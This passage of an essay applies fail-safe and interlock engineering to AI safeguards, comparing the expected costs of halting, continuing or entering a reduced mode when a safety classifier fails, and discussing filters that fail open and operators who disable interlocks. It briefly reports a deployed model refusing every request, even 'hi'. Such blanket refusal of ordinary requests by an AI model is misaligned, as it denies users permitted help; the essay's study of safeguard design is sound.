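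Engineers make some systems fail-operational, which means they keep working after a failure. Schneider points out that halting a faulty processor is not enough when results have to arrive on time. A job that takes *N* processors needs *N* + *f* to survive *f* failures, so a four-processor job needs six to survive two. Halting is still useful because the remaining processors don't have to deal with corrupted results from the faulty one.

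A backup can take over only if the system can identify which component has failed. If two computers give different results, one is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. With three computers, the two working ones can outvote a single faulty one. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* describes SIFT, an experimental computer for controlling aircraft. Its designers distinguished only between units that had failed and units that hadn't, rather than trying to predict how modern circuits would fail.

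In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the experience of aviation and other critical industries to AI. They note that no single fault in a civil aircraft may lead to a catastrophic failure. This rules out joint necessity for any function that keeps the aircraft flying. They cite the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an egregious case of designers not dealing with a fault in a single sensor.

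Like Perrow, they point out that a safety device brings hazards of its own, and this applies to an automatic shutdown too. An attacker can cause an outage by disabling whichever safety component is easiest to reach, and every component added to the rule makes accidental outages more likely. An outage is an annoyance for a chatbot that writes marketing copy, but it could be much worse for an AI system that monitors hospital patients.

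Many systems can do something between shutting down and running as usual. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend designing critical systems to fail to a safe or minimum-loss state and then recover. In an example from the National Academies, a car that cannot identify an object 100 meters ahead should slow down and move closer, which may let its cameras recognize the object. A chatbot that has lost its weapons classifier could refuse all questions about chemistry and biology but keep answering the rest.

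Suppose that this reduced mode costs the operator of the earlier chatbot $5,000 an hour and removes 90 per cent of the added risk. The average costs for an hour are then:

| Added chance of harm | Continue as usual | Reduced mode | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 | $5,100 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $1,000,000 | $105,000 | $50,000 |

The reduced mode has the lowest expected loss when the added chance of harm is between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 220. Operators seldom know this probability precisely, so an option that works reasonably well across a wide range is attractive. However, it only works if the operator can identify risky requests without the missing classifier, and a crude list of forbidden words might be good enough to do this for an hour.

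### What AI companies disclose

AI companies publish much more about how well their safeguards work than about what happens when one is unavailable. Microsoft is unusually explicit that its Azure OpenAI content filter fails open. According to an older version of its documentation, *Content filtering*, an application still receives the reply when the filter fails to run, and only a developer who checks for the warning will know that the reply wasn't filtered. When the filter wrongly blocks a prompt, the application receives an error code and no reply.

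People therefore notice a false alarm more easily than a missing filter. Keeping the system running when a filter fails may be reasonable if the filter mainly catches insults in business software, where an outage does more harm than an occasional rude reply. It would be hard to defend for a classifier that screens for help with biological weapons.

Anthropic has disclosed more than most about safeguards that failed without anyone noticing, but has said less about what its models do when a classifier crashes. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections. These controls are in effect an interlock against the kind of configuration error that left the contractors' traffic unfiltered. They are aimed at accidents, so an employee might still be able to weaken the protections deliberately.

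### Interlocks that people switch off

An interlock that often stops a system for no good reason gives people a motive to disable it. Public irritation helped to end the seat belt interlock, and AI users have similar complaints. In April 2026, Xinyu He reported on a Microsoft forum, in *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded with "I'm sorry"* (2026), that a model had suddenly begun to refuse everything, even "hi". Xinyu He did not yet know whether content filtering was the cause, but asked whether it could be disabled altogether if it was.

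False alarms also raise the break-even probability. If only one halt in five responds to a real failure, the operator accepts five outages to prevent the harm from one failure. In the chatbot example, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 400. An operator who overrides the interlock after many false alarms may be making a sensible choice for the average alarm, but the override also removes protection in the rare case the interlock was built for.

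Just making the safeguard more cautious doesn't avoid this, since the wider safety margin that Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5's classifiers also meant blocking more harmless requests. Halting the whole service every time a classifier flagged a request would interrupt users intolerably often. Halting only when the classifier itself stops working would cause far fewer interruptions, and switching to a reduced mode instead would make each one less disruptive.

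Who can restart the system also matters. The Therac-25's operators had patients waiting and could dismiss most faults with one key. AECL's first repair plan added a shutdown circuit that only administrative staff could reset. Microsoft likewise requires customers to get approval before they turn its filters off completely. Both measures take the decision away from the person under the most pressure to keep the system running, though whoever makes it can still decide badly.
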